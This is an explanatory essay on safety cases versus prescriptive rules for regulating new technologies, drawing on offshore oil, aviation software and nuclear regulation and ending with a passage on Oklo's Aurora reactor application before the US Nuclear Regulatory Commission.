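# Safety cases for new technologies that have no established rules

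## Rules, goals and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and an assessor who works for a regulator or is otherwise independent of the developer judges whether it succeeds. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before they can go into use. Safety cases also appeal to people who must regulate a technology that has no detailed rules yet, though specialists disagree about whether they suit that purpose.

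The usual alternative is a rule that tells the developer what to do. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use a cliff to explain the difference. A regulator can order the owner of a clifftop to install a metre-high rail along the edge, or to prevent people from falling over it. The first order is a prescriptive rule, which names the means of being safe, such as a design feature, a test or a procedure. The second is goal-based regulation, which states the safety result and leaves the developer to choose the means and justify them.

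An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. Checking that an owner has prevented falls is harder, because the inspector has to judge whether an unfamiliar arrangement will work. The owner therefore has to give reasons for believing that it will.

### A small safety case

Suppose the owner does not want a rail because the ground at the edge crumbles and the posts would work loose. She proposes instead to move the path ten metres inland and plant a thick hedge on its seaward side. This would breach the prescriptive rule, but a regulator who sets only the goal would let her go ahead if she can show that the hedge and the new path achieve that goal.

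She starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Walkers might stumble over the edge, lose the path in fog, push through the hedge to take a photograph, or fall when part of the cliff collapses. A rail would help prevent stumbles over the edge but would not protect walkers from a collapse.

She also needs an acceptance criterion, which is the stated level of risk or performance that her case must show she has met. Suppose the local council sets it at no more than one fatal fall per million visits. Her case consists of claims (what she asserts), arguments (why the evidence supports each claim) and evidence (the tests, analyses or records she relies on). A simplified version might run as follows.

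| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers will not reach the edge by accident | Anyone who strays from the path meets the hedge first, and nobody can walk through it unawares | An inspection of the whole hedge; a trial with volunteers at night |
| The cliff edge will not reach the path within ten years | The edge retreats slowly, and the largest known collapse took much less than ten metres | Thirty years of survey maps; a geologist's report |
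| The path will stay safe | A warden checks hedge and edge every month and can close the path | The inspection schedule; the warden's log |

Without the middle column, she would have only maps and logs, and the council would have to guess what they proved. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority and two for the safety consultancy Adelard, also distinguish direct evidence from backing evidence. Direct evidence bears on the claim itself, as the survey maps do on the retreat of the cliff. Backing evidence gives grounds for trusting the direct evidence, such as a record that the surveyors measured from the same fixed mark each time.

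Opening the path and counting falls would take too long to show that the risk meets the council's criterion of one in a million per visit. If the path had 50,000 visits in its first year and nobody fell, the count would show only that the risk is below about 60 in a million, sixty times the criterion. This follows from a standard statistical rule of thumb: if no events occur in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. Meeting the criterion this way would take about three million visits without a fatal fall, or sixty years at the same rate. Software engineers have the same problem. Penny and colleagues put the limit of convincing reliability testing at a mean time between failures of about 100,000 hours, which is over eleven years. Beyond such limits, a developer has to rely on analysis or on experience with something similar, and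 needs a fuller argument to connect this evidence to the claim.

In the example, the assessor is the council's engineer. She might ask whether the volunteers included children, whether the maps cover this stretch of coast, and why the case omits photographers, a hazard that the owner's own analysis had identified. The owner then has to answer or change the design. An assessor should press harder when a false claim would have worse consequences. Penny and colleagues describe a draft regulation for air traffic software that has five levels of rigour. At the higher levels, the developer has to supply a second, independent argument for the same claim. At every level, the developer must also show that the evidence came from the version of the software that will run.

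Safety cases for real systems can contain many claims, each resting on others, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. Habli and colleagues trace this practice to research in the 1990s, which borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on informal logic. That research produced two notations, Claim Argument Evidence and the Goal Structuring Notation. Both make the reasoning visible, so that an assessor can point to the step that fails.

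### As low as reasonably practicable

An acceptance criterion need not be a number. In his review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson points out that one of the most important goals in British safety law is qualitative: employers must ensure health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the corresponding test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as requiring the same tests.

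The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether the Board should have made the roof and sides of a mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison. He added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

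The word "gross" makes ALARP stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a net below the cliff edge would cost £20,000 a year and save the owner £2,000 a year in patrols. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* offsets such savings against the cost, so the sacrifice is £18,000 a year. If the council values the reduction in risk at £15,000 a year, the net would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to install it, because a ratio of 1.2 to 1 is hardly gross disproportion. If the reduction in risk were worth only £500 a year, the ratio would be 36 to 1 and she would have a good case for not installing the net. Asquith's formula doesn't include a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so the decision depends a good deal on judgement.

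Whoever creates the risk bears the burden of proof. Barrell (1992), who then ran HSE's Offshore Safety Division, stresses in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the company has to show it has taken every reasonably practicable measure. ALARP can also require further measures after a company has met a numerical limit. If the clifftop owner reaches one death in a million visits and a cheap sign would reduce the risk further, she has to put up the sign.

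### How detailed rules arise

In 1862 a pumping-engine beam broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft. The 204 miners below suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) opens with this example. The rule shows prescription at its best because it was short, universal, easy to check and aimed at what had gone wrong.

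Many other rules have a similar history. Regulators learn from an accident that a hazard is real and how it unfolds. Operating experience, the record of a technology's use, failures and near misses in service, gives them some idea of how often the hazard recurs and whether a remedy lasts. Once engineers across most of an industry fit the same safeguard in the same place, a regulator can require it of everyone. Penny and colleagues call prescriptive regulations "a distillation of past experience". Experience is easier to turn into rules when the systems resemble one another. Wilkinson thinks that prescription works for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a small number of classes, whereas even oil platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment.

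By 1970 Britain had many rules of this kind, and the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review them. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) describes the committee's findings. Nearly 500 sets of regulations supported nine main groups of statutes. The Robens report (1972) quoted the social reformer Sidney Webb, who complained in 1910 that each statute aimed at "remedying a single ascertained evil". A new regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Acts involved a breach of a specific regulation. Much of the harm therefore lay outside the regulations, although they may have prevented other accidents that were never counted.

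The Robens committee recommended a statement of general duties, with regulations and codes of practice to supply the detail. The Trades Union Congress had told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Parliament nevertheless put broad duties at the centre of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, qualified by the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable".

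### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 made it unlawful to run a nuclear site without a licence. Cullen attributes this approach to the size of the hazard, real or perceived. He also notes that the licensing body takes on a heavy responsibility and has to invest heavily in expertise.

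Chemical plants came next. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a works in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 workers. Two years later a plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin. A major accident often needs several faults to coincide, and the same combination may never recur, so a rule about modifications like the one at Flixborough, similar to Parliament's response to Hartley, might not have prevented the next accident. Regulations of 1984 therefore required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to send HSE a safety case showing that they had identified their major hazards and had adequate controls in place. HSE could demand improvements, but it did not formally accept or reject the case.

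On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. On the day its report was published, the energy secretary told Parliament the inquiry had found that communication had failed, management control was weak, and the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that its platform was safe (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, but the inspection system had put too little emphasis on how the company managed safety.

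Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should comprehensively assess the safety of each installation and present the assessment to the regulator as a safety case. The case had to cover the company's safety management system, control of major hazards, temporary refuge, and means of escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Barrell defended this step against objections from industry, arguing that it would make no sense to require a demonstration of safety and then decline to say whether it succeeded.

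Under the regulations, which took effect in 1993, an operator can be prosecuted for not following the procedures in its own safety case, so the company in effect writes rules for itself that a court can enforce. Assessment also required many staff: Barrell's division began with about 100 in April 1991, had 226 a year later, and planned for about 400 by 1994.

Cullen wanted the main offshore regulations to set objectives and some others to keep prescribing measures in detail, and he later described the regulator's task as finding the right "mix". A 1995 regulation sets a goal by requiring operators to take "appropriate measures" to protect people from fire and explosion. Another regulation, which the government introduced after the disaster, requires emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and governs where they go. The duty to prepare a safety case is itself a fixed requirement, though the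 operator decides what to argue in it. In Wilkinson's experience as a regulator in Britain and Australia, it is not unusual for one regime to contain both kinds of requirement.

Some approaches fall between prescriptive rules and goals. Under the 1974 Act, a company may depart from an approved code of practice, but if HSE prosecutes, the company must prove that it complied with the law in another way. A safety case can also draw on prescriptive material. Penny and colleagues count compliance with a recognised standard as useful evidence, which a developer will usually have to supplement with evidence about the particular product.

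The developer of a new technology has much less to draw on. There may have been no accidents yet, or too few to reveal a pattern. The operating record is short, and rival firms may still be trying quite different designs, leaving no common practice for a regulator to adopt. HSE partly provides for this with guidance for its own staff on judging whether a company has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves that guidance for situations where there is a risk of disaster, as at a nuclear or petrochemical site, and for activities unusual enough that good practice "is not yet established".

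## The argument for safety cases before rules exist, and the objection to it

A regulator facing a new technology with no established rules could borrow rules from an older technology, write new ones on little evidence, or ask the developer to make a safety case. The argument for asking the developer starts with how rules develop.

Penny and colleagues warn that rules based on past experience can be inappropriate for an innovating industry and, at worst, can create dangers of their own. The clifftop rail rule could do this where the edge crumbles, because an owner who obeyed it would dig post holes in the weakest soil and give walkers something to lean on. A regulator's rules also record the best engineering practice of the day, so they may eventually stop companies from adopting later improvements.

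The computer scientist John Rushby argues in *Scientific Certification* that standards work well in fields that are stable or change slowly, because each revision can include the lessons learned since the last, but are less suitable for novel problems and methods. He develops the point in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), where "assurance case" is the general term for a safety case or a similar argument about another property, such as security. His main example is DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. As of 2015, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. Because this record comes from particular kinds of aircraft and particular ways of writing software, Rushby thinks its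 relevance becomes unclear for new kinds of system, such as one that links aircraft more closely with equipment on the ground.

Penny and colleagues think that if the old rules fit a new design badly, the innovator is better placed than the regulator to work out what would make it safe. Some hazards only appear as the design proceeds. Under SW01, the draft air traffic regulation they describe, choosing an operating system is a decision that could affect safety, so the developer has to analyse it for hazards. If the developer finds one, they must devise a defence and write it down as a new requirement. A regulator could hardly have written that requirement beforehand, because the hazard came from a choice the developer had not yet made.

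Another argument for safety cases is that they put responsibility back on the company. Under prescriptive rules, a company has met its legal duty once it has done what the rules prescribe, and if an accident happens anyway, people blame the rule and whoever wrote it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends this argument to AI developers. Under SW01, the developer must make the risks of the software tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator must see arguments and evidence that the developer has done so. A developer that cannot show its system is safe would fail, even if the system were perfectly safe.

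Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore regime, says that prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough there. He argues that rulemaking "could never have kept up" with changes in technology and would have stifled innovation, including in safety. He gives no example of a rule that fell behind, so the claim rests mainly on his judgement as an experienced participant.

So far the argument shows that old rules may not fit and that the developer knows more than the regulator, but not that the developer knows enough.

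### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people said at the time that safety cases would solve the American offshore industry's problems. She read everything she could find on them and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the paper that Wilkinson reviewed. She summarised her arguments in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for system safety engineers, and added to them in another post two days later.

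In the later post, Leveson's argument most relevant to new technology is that regulators are moving towards setting goals before engineers have techniques for finding out whether a design meets them. Careful assessors would not solve this problem, because they would lack an adequate method of analysis, just as developers do.

Leveson's example is a new standard for air traffic control, which set goals and gave the supporting analysis in an appendix. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written it, and many people had vetted it. Her project still easily found important cases that the analysis had missed. The analysts had used fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and event trees, which work forward from a first fault to its possible results. According to Leveson, they had assumed that accidents happen only when components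 fail. Such an analysis will miss an accident in which two pieces of software each work as specified, but the designers of one had not thought about the other. She also complains of probabilities "pulled from thin air", particularly for human behaviour.

Leveson does not name the standard or list the missing cases, which makes the example hard to check. It also doesn't quite fit what she is criticizing, because the faulty analysis came from the agencies and experts who wrote the standard, not from a developer arguing for its own product. Prescriptive rules based on the same analysis would have had the same gaps. The example is good evidence that the methods of analysis were weak, but weaker evidence that regulators should avoid safety cases.

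A more specific objection is that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports a conclusion already held. A developer who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Leveson says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, and she blames this bias, which she thinks affects assessors too. Unless someone finds a way to counter it, she expects individually argued cases to be less effective than rules based on precedent. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

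Leveson also doubts that regulators can find good enough assessors. If applicants may use any kind of argument and any method of analysis, an assessor has to be able to evaluate all of them. She knows few people who could do this well and does not count herself among them. A European regulator once told her that he could not do without probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the likelihood of accidents from the likelihood of the faults that cause them. He said the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted applicants' calculations that the systems would meet their targets. He had no answer when Leveson asked how his staff could know that the results were even reasonable if they did not understand the designs.

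Even a regulator with suitable experts might not have enough of them. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 people, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, for audit and compliance work on 105 offshore installations. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She thinks the United States could never hire as many people or commit as much money as Britain and Norway do, and that oversight under an American safety case regime would therefore become inadequate.

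### Why should software be different?

In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010) compare software engineering with other engineering fields. They accept that software fails in its own way, but ask whether this justifies a kind of regulation that other fields don't use.

Maibaum and colleagues take the Canadian code for concrete buildings as their model. For thin shells, the code sets a minimum strength for the concrete at 28 days and lists simplifying assumptions that an engineer may make about how it behaves. For footings, it specifies how to calculate the bending moment. An inspector can check compliance objectively, and the code allows for differences in engineers' ability. It is conservative, and civil engineers accept that safety comes before creativity. Maibaum and colleagues reply to the charge that prescriptive rules are always out of date by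 saying that regulators update such codes frequently.

Maibaum and colleagues borrow a distinction from Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering. In normal design, engineers use established methods with standard analyses behind them. In radical design, some of this is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. Maibaum and colleagues fear that safety cases help the software industry keep avoiding normal design. An assessor who deals with a hundred similar products under a code learns what a good one looks like, but an assessor who reads a hundred different arguments has little chance to build that expertise and few tools for judging whether any one of them is sound. They like safety cases as a way to structure an argument, but they object to letting every developer choose a different argument.

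This objection applies more to established industries than to new technologies. As Maibaum and colleagues stress, the concrete code works because tests have confirmed the theory behind it. Nobody can write a code like that for a design that few people have built. But the objection still implies that regulators who accept safety cases because there are no rules should use what they learn to write some. A regulator who is still reading one-off arguments after decades of operating experience has missed a chance to make the job easier and more reliable.

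### What a young technology leaves out of its case

A technology's immaturity weakens every part of its safety case, beginning with the hazard analysis. Rushby (2015) observes that this analysis, taken to its limit, would require a developer to think of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. The possibilities may be infinite, but the budget is limited. For an old technology, past accidents have already revealed some of the hazards. For a new one, analysts must rely on imagination and on comparisons with other systems, which may be misleading. In the clifftop example, the owner's hazard analysis had listed the photographers, so the council's engineer could ask why the owner had then left them out. A reviewer has no such clue to a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the case looks complete.

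The argument that connects evidence to claims is also weaker for a new technology. A geologist can predict how fast a cliff will retreat using a model that other geologists have checked against other cliffs, but the developer of a new kind of machine may have an equally detailed model with no record of successful predictions. Rushby adds that even for well-understood systems, specialists have no generally agreed way to assess safety arguments, which are mostly inductive, meaning that their evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. An assessor who has small doubts about twenty steps, for example, has no accepted method for deciding how much to doubt the whole argument.

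Failure data are also missing, and a little mathematics shows how much this matters. The rule of thumb from the clifftop example also works for hours of operation. Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is then e^(−*pT*). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, the developer needs a run so long that a system with a rate of *p* or worse would complete it without a failure at most one time in twenty:

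e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *pT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*p*.

If the acceptance criterion is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, *p* is 1/10,000,000 and the developer needs 30 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, a single unit would take about 3,400 years, and a thousand units would take nearly three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47 million hours. Penny and colleagues put the limit for convincing reliability tests at a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, a hundredth of what this criterion requires.

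Shorter tests can mislead. A system that failed once in 100,000 hours would be a hundred times too dangerous, yet it would have about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-hour test without a failure. The calculation also favors the developer, because it assumes that the test conditions match real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the design stays the same throughout. Developers of new technologies often change their designs, and after a major change they may have to start counting test hours again from zero.

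A developer with an established product can fill some of the gap with the service records of earlier versions. A developer without such records has to rely more on analysis, and therefore on models that nobody has yet checked.

The acceptance criterion may be uncertain too. The council could look at other coastal paths before deciding that one death in a million visits was tolerable. A regulator of a new technology may find nothing comparable, or several comparisons that give different answers. The ALARP test doesn't need a number, but it needs a list of precautions that the developer could reasonably take, and people will disagree about that list where there is no established good practice. The developer may then propose a criterion because the system happens to meet it.

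### Would rules do any better?

Someone who writes rules for a new technology needs the same missing knowledge. Leveson points out that it is hard to give evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson answers that prescriptive rules have the same problem, since the regulator is in effect promising that anyone who follows them will be safe. Similarly, Rushby suggests in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that people who write a standard are constructing a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but generally don't write the argument down.

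This can cause trouble later. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer explains why they meet its objectives, which is difficult because the document doesn't explain why its own methods do. When Rushby examined its section on reviews of high-level software requirements, some objectives had an obvious purpose, which was to ensure that the software requirements cover everything in the system requirements and add nothing else. He had to work out what the other five were for. Tracy White, an engineer who replied to Leveson on the mailing list, had seen developers make a similar omission. Those used to prescriptive rules would write a safety case which said that the system was safe because they had done *x*, *y* and *z*, without explaining why these were enough for that project.

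The reply works against detailed new rules for a new technology, but less well against crude ones. A council that knew nothing about erosion could close all land within a hundred metres of the cliff edge. The rule would protect people despite the council's ignorance, though it would also close a lot of footpath. But this works only because everyone knows that it is safer to be further from the edge. With a new technology, people may not know which changes would make it safer. An extra safety device can introduce a new way to fail, and a limit on one hazard can make another worse.

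Defenders can also point out that an assessor may refuse a case. Someone who meets a prescriptive rule normally gets permission, even if the inspector feels uneasy about the design. A developer who submits a safety case has to persuade the assessor, who should refuse if the evidence is poor. On this view, ignorance leads to refusals, which at least hurt nobody directly. That is true only where assessors can recognise a poor case, which Leveson's European regulator could no longer do, and have the power and backing to turn it down.

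An assessor also has to decide how much evidence to demand. SW01 has five levels of rigour, which depend mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. Penny and colleagues thought that a regulator should also look harder at a project with a novel solution, complex requirements or a long chain of inexperienced contractors than at a small system much like one that already works. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs, but found no procedure for setting the level that was suitable for a published regulation. The service provider therefore sets it, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. This is a problem for the defence, which relies on assessors to ask for more evidence when a technology is new, because they then have to use more discretion with less experience to guide them.

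Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He says this bias is why British and Australian offshore regulators emphasize rigorous challenge so much, and he complains that her paper pays too little attention to what an effective regulator does. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), note that outside reviewers tend to be involved only periodically and mostly towards the end. They want developers to look from the start for "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might fail, and to record them along with the answers. Someone can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This may well bring out evidence that the developer would rather not think about, but it won't bring out a hazard that nobody knows of, so it is a better answer to bias than to immaturity. Andrew Rae of the University of York, who tried to sum up the mailing-list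 debate, thought the participants had one scientific disagreement, which was about whether an explicit safety argument makes confirmation bias worse.

Wilkinson answers the objection about expertise by saying that regulators in Britain and Australia seemed to have higher status and better pay than those in the United States, at least in the past. Safety cases need regulators like these to work, and Leveson argues that some countries won't have them. A new technology brings few applications at first, so the number of assessors may matter less than whether any of them understand it. Developers have trouble finding experts too. Penny and colleagues report that some contractors working under earlier goal-based defence standards struggled to produce reasonable arguments or convincing evidence. Safety specialists were scarce, and companies often expected them to justify a system after other engineers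 had designed it.

### Waiting, stopgap rules and limited trials

A regulator who finds both rules and safety cases unconvincing could refuse permission until the technology matures. This may be right if the possible harm is very large or irreversible. But people learn how a technology performs by using it, so unless someone tests it in the meantime, or another country allows its use, the regulator may know little more in ten years than she does today.

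Until something better comes along, Leveson would prefer an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard for system safety. It requires developers to plan and carry out particular tasks, including hazard analysis. Because it prescribes tasks rather than a design, regulators can apply it to a technology that has no standard design yet. She admits that it isn't perfect. An inspector can confirm that the developer has done a hazard analysis, but has to use judgement to decide whether the analysis is any good. If the available methods are inadequate, as Leveson says they are, requiring developers to use them won't fix the methods.

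Leveson's stopgap makes it harder for a developer to argue its way out of the work. She reports that some of the companies promoting safety cases in the United States hope to escape the rigorous hazard analysis now required of them. Wilkinson denies that this motive lay behind the British regime, which companies found neither cheap nor easy. White adds that a proper safety case would include a rigorous hazard analysis and compliance with recognised standards among its claims. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, because a regulator can require certain tasks and also require the developer to explain why they are sufficient for its system. The British offshore regulations do something like this, since they specify what a safety case has to contain.

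Limited trials directly address the shortage of evidence. If a developer runs 100 units for 1,000 hours each without a failure, the same rule as before gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 hours. If 1,000 units then run for 1,000 hours each, that rate would still allow up to 30 failures. A trial without failures therefore can't show that the next, larger one will have none, and the regulator has to be able to tolerate the failures that the data have not ruled out.

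One way to do this is to limit the harm a failure could cause, for instance by keeping people away or having someone ready to switch the system off. The developer then needs to show only that few people would be hurt if the system failed. The evidence can come from familiar things such as fences and distances, even if the system is poorly understood. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby similarly advises weakening the claim where strong evidence is lacking and dealing with the resulting hazard elsewhere in the design. Trials are much less useful when the harm could spread beyond the test site or take years to appear.

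A trial of this kind needs its own safety case, but a modest one. The argument for safety cases seems most plausible here, where the developer claims little at first and asks for more as evidence comes in, and least plausible when a developer wants permission for full-scale use based on analysis alone.

### The evidence on whether safety cases work

Leveson complains that advocates have not collected scientific evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches. Wilkinson agrees that few rigorous studies exist, and explains that they would be hard to do because major accidents are rare and nobody can identify an accident that a safety case prevented. Statistics on ordinary workplace injuries are more plentiful, but they do not correlate with the risk of disaster.

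The most favourable figures for safety cases come from the North Sea. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents recurred there until the safety case regime began, and then ceased. He cites an estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a risk consultancy, that the accidents avoided would have cost more than twice as much as the regime. The estimate assumes that accidents would otherwise have continued at their historical rate. But other things also changed after Piper Alpha. Operators had to fit emergency shutdown valves, the regulator doubled its staff within a year, and the industry had seen a platform burn. The figures can't separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of these other changes.

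Leveson's evidence against safety cases is no better. She wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson could find no source for this and says that the published North Sea data do not support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show what difference it made. Leveson also observes that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on prescriptive rules. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied on the mailing list that the documents behind an American aircraft certificate are themselves a safety case. His definition is much broader than hers, and under it civil aviation uses safety cases too, so her comparison no longer holds.

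Wilkinson thinks that Leveson should have quoted more from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards, sometimes because a company was thinking about its operations systematically for the first time. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, which may differ from real ones. Even if companies learned a great deal about their hazards, they might have learned as much from a compulsory hazard analysis without a safety case.

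Habli and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues as the main work on effectiveness. Rinehart's team identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer a more efficient route to certification. The team's evidence came from published literature, very little of it systematic and empirical, and from interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) had already pointed out the lack of evidence. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, conclude that the evidence for their value is poor. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, so the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. A company that spends money on a safety case will probably spend less on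 some other safety measure. An experiment could in principle settle this, but it would mean paying for the same safety work twice, which few managers would agree to do.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an old technology. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan, having flown that type of aircraft since 1969. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors, missed the key dangers and had become a paperwork exercise. He warned that people should use safety cases to manage risk, not to assume safety. Wilkinson thinks Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed example of a safety case regime. But the accident shows that decades of operating experience do not make a safety case reliable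 if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. It therefore supports Leveson's worry about confirmation bias more than her worry about immature methods.

### What to ask of a particular technology

None of this evidence compares new technologies with old ones, so the dispute has to be tested on individual cases. Each test should first establish whether people knew the main hazards when the developer made its argument. If an accident later came from a hazard nobody had listed, Leveson's objection was right about that technology. If the hazard was listed but the developer underestimated it, the problem may have been the evidence or the people who judged it.

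It also matters whether anyone could have gathered the evidence the claim needed at a reasonable cost and before the system went into full use. Thirty million hours of testing may be impractical, but a fire test or a fenced trial may be feasible. The assessor must also be considered, including whether she knew enough to see what was missing and whether she could refuse permission or demand changes without being overruled.

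The last question, whether rules followed, takes longer to answer. If safety cases are a sensible way to begin, regulators should be able to use the early arguments and the experience that follows to write standards for later developers. Maibaum and colleagues' complaint applies if every developer is still starting from nothing years later.

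## New reactor designs: Oklo's Aurora before the US regulator

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States uses ordinary water to carry heat away from its fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these reactors, wrote its rules with them in mind. The water is under high pressure, so many of the rules deal with broken pipes, cracks in the steel vessel and leaks from the containment building. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, describes the two older sets of licensing rules, Part 50 and Part 52, as largely tailored to large reactors of this type. Under Part 50 a company gets separate permits to build and to operate a reactor, while Part 52 allows a combined licence for both.

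A reactor cooled by molten salt or liquid metal may contain no high-pressure water. Some of the rules then guard against accidents that can't happen, while hazards of the new design, such as sodium catching fire in air, may get little attention. The developer can ask for exemptions, but has to explain why the reactor will be safe without each rule. In doing so, the developer writes parts of a safety case, even if nobody has asked for one by name.

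Oklo, a Silicon Valley company, applied on 11 March 2020 for a combined licence for a small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. It was the first such application for an advanced reactor that the NRC accepted for review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. Aurora was to generate about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cool end, would carry the heat out of its metal fuel. Aurora was a fast reactor, meaning it would not slow its neutrons as water-cooled reactors do.

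Oklo gave the NRC a list of rules that it thought did not apply to Aurora, arguing that a rule applies only where the assumptions behind it hold. The NRC went by the plain wording of each rule. In the NRC's *Oklo Step 1 Technical Review of Key Safety and Design Aspect Activities* (2020), the staff agreed that some rules were irrelevant, but listed 14 requirements that Oklo would have to meet or seek exemptions from. Another six applied to all reactors but referred to further rules that covered only water-cooled ones, so the staff said they would work out those exemptions themselves. The 14 included a set of measures dating from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC considered 17 of these measures technically relevant to Aurora, including a control room simulator, although Oklo planned to have no licensed operators, only monitors who could do nothing to the reactor except shut it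 down.

The existing rules were a poor fit for Aurora, but that was not why the application failed. In November 2020 the NRC settled which rules applied, and the remaining questions were about Oklo's own argument.

### The claim that nothing would escape

Oklo's *Final Safety Analysis Report* (2020) opens with the heading "The safety case". Its main argument was that Aurora was too small and simple to do much harm. The core would produce 4 megawatts of heat, about a quarter of what a single fuel assembly produces at Diablo Canyon, a large plant in California. A reactor keeps producing some heat after it shuts down, and in a large plant this can melt the fuel if cooling fails. Aurora would produce 153 kilowatts of this heat after 30 seconds and 21 kilowatts after a day, and the heat would pass through tens of tons of surrounding metal to the air without pumps. Oklo (2020) added that after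 20 years the core would hold less than half a per cent of the fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) that a large water-cooled reactor holds halfway through one fuel cycle.

Oklo claimed that no credible accident would release any radioactive material, although it could have made the weaker argument that even a bad accident would release little. To support its claim, Oklo looked for the "maximum credible accident", the worst one that could realistically happen, and calculated the result. In the accident it chose, the reactor loses all its normal cooling and one of three shutdown rods fails to go in. In the calculation, the fuel stayed well below its melting point of 1,200°C, so Oklo concluded that the fission products would stay inside it.

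The NRC's staff asked how Oklo had decided that no worse accident was credible. Oklo replied that a credible accident had to be physically possible in this design and had to begin with a single event. That event could cause several failures, and Oklo also assumed one further failure. But a reviewer could not tell from this how Oklo decided that something was "not mechanistically possible", or why two unrelated events could never coincide. In the NRC's *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review* (2020), the staff asked for the criteria, the reliability figures behind them, and the systematic search that had produced the list of possible accidents.

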